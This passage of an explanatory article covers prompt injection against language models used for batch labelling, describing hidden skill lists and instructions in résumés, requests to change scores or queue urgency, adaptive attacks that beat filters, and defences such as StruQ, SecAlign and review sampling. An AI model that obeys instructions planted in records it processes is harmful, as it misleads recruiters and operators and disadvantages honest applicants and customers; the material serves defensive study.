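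No adjustment of this kind would make the filter remove false facts. The unwanted text in its training examples is always a request from an unrelated task. A hidden list of skills contains no request and is relevant to assessing an applicant, so the filter has been trained to keep it. Over 90% of the hidden text in the hireEZ résumés was of this type. The filter can detect whether a sentence belongs in a résumé, but a false claim of ten years' experience belongs there as much as a true one. The operator needs another source, such as a reference from a former employer, to tell them apart.

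### Separating the task from the record

A developer can also train the main model to treat the record as data, instead of cleaning the record first. *StruQ* compares prompt injection to an attack on early payphones, which carried voices and control signals on the same line. Callers could get free calls by playing the right tone into the handset, until phone companies moved the control signals to a separate channel.

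The StruQ method gives a model two inputs, one for the task and one for the record. Software joins them with reserved markers and deletes anything in the record that imitates those markers. The developers then train the model to ignore instructions in the record, using examples that contain them. On two families of open models, every handwritten attack they tried succeeded less than 2% of the time.

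Unlike the repaired phone network, a model trained this way still receives both channels, and only its training keeps it from following instructions in the record.

SecAlign, a later method, trains the model on pairs of answers. Each input *x* contains a task and a record with a stray instruction. The preferred answer *y*₊ carries out the task, and the rejected answer *y*₋ carries out the stray instruction. Training minimises

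loss = −log σ( β log [π(*y*₊|*x*) / π₀(*y*₊|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*₋|*x*) / π₀(*y*₋|*x*)] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the original model's probability, σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than in the original model.

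Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found a serious flaw in this training. The stray instruction always came at the end of the record, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's own request. In one example, it returned an empty reply. The researchers therefore put about half of the stray instructions at the start. They also used the original model's own answers as training examples, so that the training would not change its style unnecessarily.

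The table compares Llama 3.3 70B with two commercial models. The second column gives the share of AgentDojo tasks each model completed when it was not under attack, and the other columns give attack success rates.

| Model | Tasks completed | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | TaskTracker | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 14.7% | 53.8% | 19.6% | 99.7% |
| With SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 12.4% |
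| With Meta-SecAlign | 84.5% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5 | 80.4% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8% | 2.3% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 74.6% |

The rise from 59.8% to 84.5% is specific to this version of Llama, which before the training often failed to call a tool or got stuck in a loop. Three other models lost one to two percentage points.

Two further tests are closer to batch work. The researchers blended two to ten injections into each of about 11,000 news articles. The attacks succeeded 52.9% of the time on the original Llama model and never on the retrained one. They also asked both models to reword commands without carrying them out. The original model did this correctly 19.8% of the time and the retrained model 78.9%. This ability is an advantage over filtering for support tickets, because the model can still read and summarise a customer's request.

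Training a model to resist injection works only if the software marks which text is untrusted. Anthropic's ticket template doesn't do this because it uses a single user message. Chen and colleagues had to deliver the data as the output of a dummy tool to use the protection built into commercial models, and a developer with a labelling pipeline could do the same.

A pipeline could also use a model trained for only one task. *StruQ* describes an earlier method, Jatmo, that trains a separate model for each task and keeps attack success below 1%. Needing a new model for every task is a serious drawback for a general assistant but a minor one for a job that assigns the same labels to millions of records. A model trained with Jatmo or SecAlign could still treat a false claim in a record as true.

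### Injection rates in 2026 system cards

AI companies publish some injection tests in *system cards*, which describe a model's abilities and risks at release. Anthropic developed one of the main benchmarks with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. According to TechFeed, the benchmark uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and work in graphical interfaces. The table combines the benchmark's results with figures reported by The Decoder, VentureBeat and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

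| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Joint benchmark | 0.5% for one attempt, 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, against an attacker who adapts | 7.03% for one attempt, 2.09% with extra safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5 | Joint benchmark | 0.2% for one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 3.77% on average |

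Newer models have improved further. In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the joint benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

The setting often matters more than the model. In the February tests of Claude Opus 4.6 reported by VentureBeat, all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, nearly all attacks would have succeeded within 20. Some scenarios were therefore much harder to attack than others, so the average success rate understates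 how vulnerable the weakest ones are.

A result of 0% doesn't prove immunity. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios are typical of real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

Defences generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a public competition to hijack agents, in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. No model withstood them all. Filters and retrained models also do worse against adaptive attacks. An adaptive attack on AgentDojo succeeded in 83% of cases despite DataFilter, and text tuned against Meta-SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter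 model succeeded in 47.1%.

### From agents to labels

System cards mostly report injection tests on agents. The card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, covers injection under agentic systems, according to the headings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In such tests, an attack typically succeeds if the agent takes an action the attacker wants, such as sending data to a stranger. An injection in a labelling job only has to change one permitted answer to another. *StruQ* points out that a request to output a particular score looks harmless, so a model's general safety training won't catch it.

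A model that resists injections in an agent test may still follow them in text tasks. In the SecAlign table, GPT-5 made an unwanted tool call in only 0.2% of the AgentDojo attacks but answered the injected question in 52.6% of the SEP items. Gemini 3 Pro's rates were 2.3% and 74.6%. Part of the gap is due to scoring, because an SEP item counted as a success if any of six attacks worked. The task also matters, since both models had rates of 0.5% or less on TaskTracker, which also uses text tasks but with different injections.

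SEP doesn't directly measure the risk to a classifier. A model that answers a stray question but still gives the right label does no harm in a pipeline that keeps only the label. The phishing tests by Koide and colleagues did measure labels, and GPT-5's failure rate in them depended heavily on the prompt and other defences. Operators therefore need to test their actual prompt on actual records, using harmless text of the same length as the injection as a control.

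For extraction, the operator should count wrong values in each field separately. An injection that has no effect on an applicant's name may still change the years of experience, and an average over all fields would hide this.

### What a reviewer can see

Recruiters don't see a résumé's hidden text when they open it as a PDF or read only the model's summary, so even a careful recruiter could approve a manipulated result. It helps to show the extracted text in a single colour and size next to the original page.

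A reviewer can also correct a wrong result, such as the label "refund" on a question about a late parcel, without knowing whether an injection or an ordinary mistake caused it. This works less well for matters of judgement, such as whether a candidate suits a job, on which the annotators in the study by Mu and colleagues often disagreed. A reviewer who sees an inflated "strong match" may accept it as a reasonable opinion. Reviewers can guard against this by recording their own judgement before they see the model's, but this takes more time.

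There is little evidence on how often reviewers catch such errors. The experiments on résumés and manuscripts measured only the model's output. ICML's organisers counted the reviews that still contained their planted phrases, but nobody knows how many other reviewers noticed the phrases and removed them. Dziemian writes that the agent competition also tested whether attackers could hijack an agent without its user noticing. That depends on how well the agent's reply conceals the attack, so it doesn't measure how carefully an employee checks a thousand labels.

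An operator can measure how often reviewers catch errors by adding records with known wrong labels to the review queue. If reviewers correct 12 of 40 such labels, they probably miss most of the real errors too. The operator has to remove the planted records afterwards so that they don't affect any decision.

### Random samples

Reviewers can't read everything in a large batch, so an operator might have them check a random sample. If a share *p* of the records has a manipulated output and reviewers recognise a share *d* of those they see, the chance that a sample of *n* records reveals at least one is

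1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

About 0.07% of the hireEZ résumés contained hidden instructions. Even if all of these had worked and reviewers recognised every case, they would have only a 30% chance of finding one in a sample of 500. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 4,300 résumés, which would take one person over 140 hours at two minutes each. If they recognised only half the cases, they would have to read twice as many.

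A random sample is a poor way to find a rare attack, but it is still worth taking because it gives an unbiased estimate of the ordinary error rate. A sudden change in that rate could indicate a problem.

### Checking the results an attacker would want

Injections usually push results in a predictable direction, so reviewers can concentrate on results that benefit the record's author. If a model shortlists ten of 300 applicants, a recruiter can check everyone whose injection could have got them onto the shortlist by reading those ten original résumés, a thirtieth of the work of reading all 300. If the recruiter removes someone, the next applicant moves up and needs the same check.

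Records close to a decision threshold also deserve attention, since a small boost can change their outcome. Suppose an employer interviews applicants who score at least 7 out of 10. Auditing only scores from 6 to 8 makes it easy to find an applicant who deserves 6 and gets 7, but would miss an injection that raises a score from 3 to 10. The operator should therefore check some of the highest scores too.

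Checking only the favourable results is less useful when most records get one. An advertising platform that approves 90% of its submissions would save only a tenth of the work this way. It could give priority to new advertisers, or to approved advertisements that will reach the most people.

Checking only favourable results also misses attacks that harm other people. A review that discredits a competitor lowers the competitor's score, and an honest applicant who loses a place to an injector is among the rejected. The random sample should therefore include some rejected records.

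### Comparing two methods

The operator can also process the same records with a second method and have people review those where the results differ. The second method should have different weaknesses from the first, even if it is no better overall. Two language models that read the same extracted text may both repeat a false verdict planted in it. A model that reads an image of the page would miss most hidden text, and a simple keyword classifier can't follow instructions, though extra keywords can mislead it.

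The number of disagreements can still be large. If two methods each sort 50,000 tickets into urgent and not urgent with 95% accuracy, and their errors are independent, they disagree on

50,000 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 4,750 tickets

A customer who wants to jump the queue needs the main model to label their ticket "urgent", so the operator can review only tickets that the main model calls urgent and the second method doesn't. This roughly halves the review work compared with reviewing every disagreement, provided that ordinary errors are equally common in both directions and both methods label most tickets correctly.

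A filter can also provide the second opinion. The operator runs the main model on both the original record and DataFilter's cleaned copy, and a person reviews the record if the labels differ. This catches cases where the filter deletes a customer's genuine request and the deletion changes the label. But it takes two calls to the main model for every record, and it would probably miss a hidden list of skills, which would remain in the cleaned copy and leave the label unchanged.
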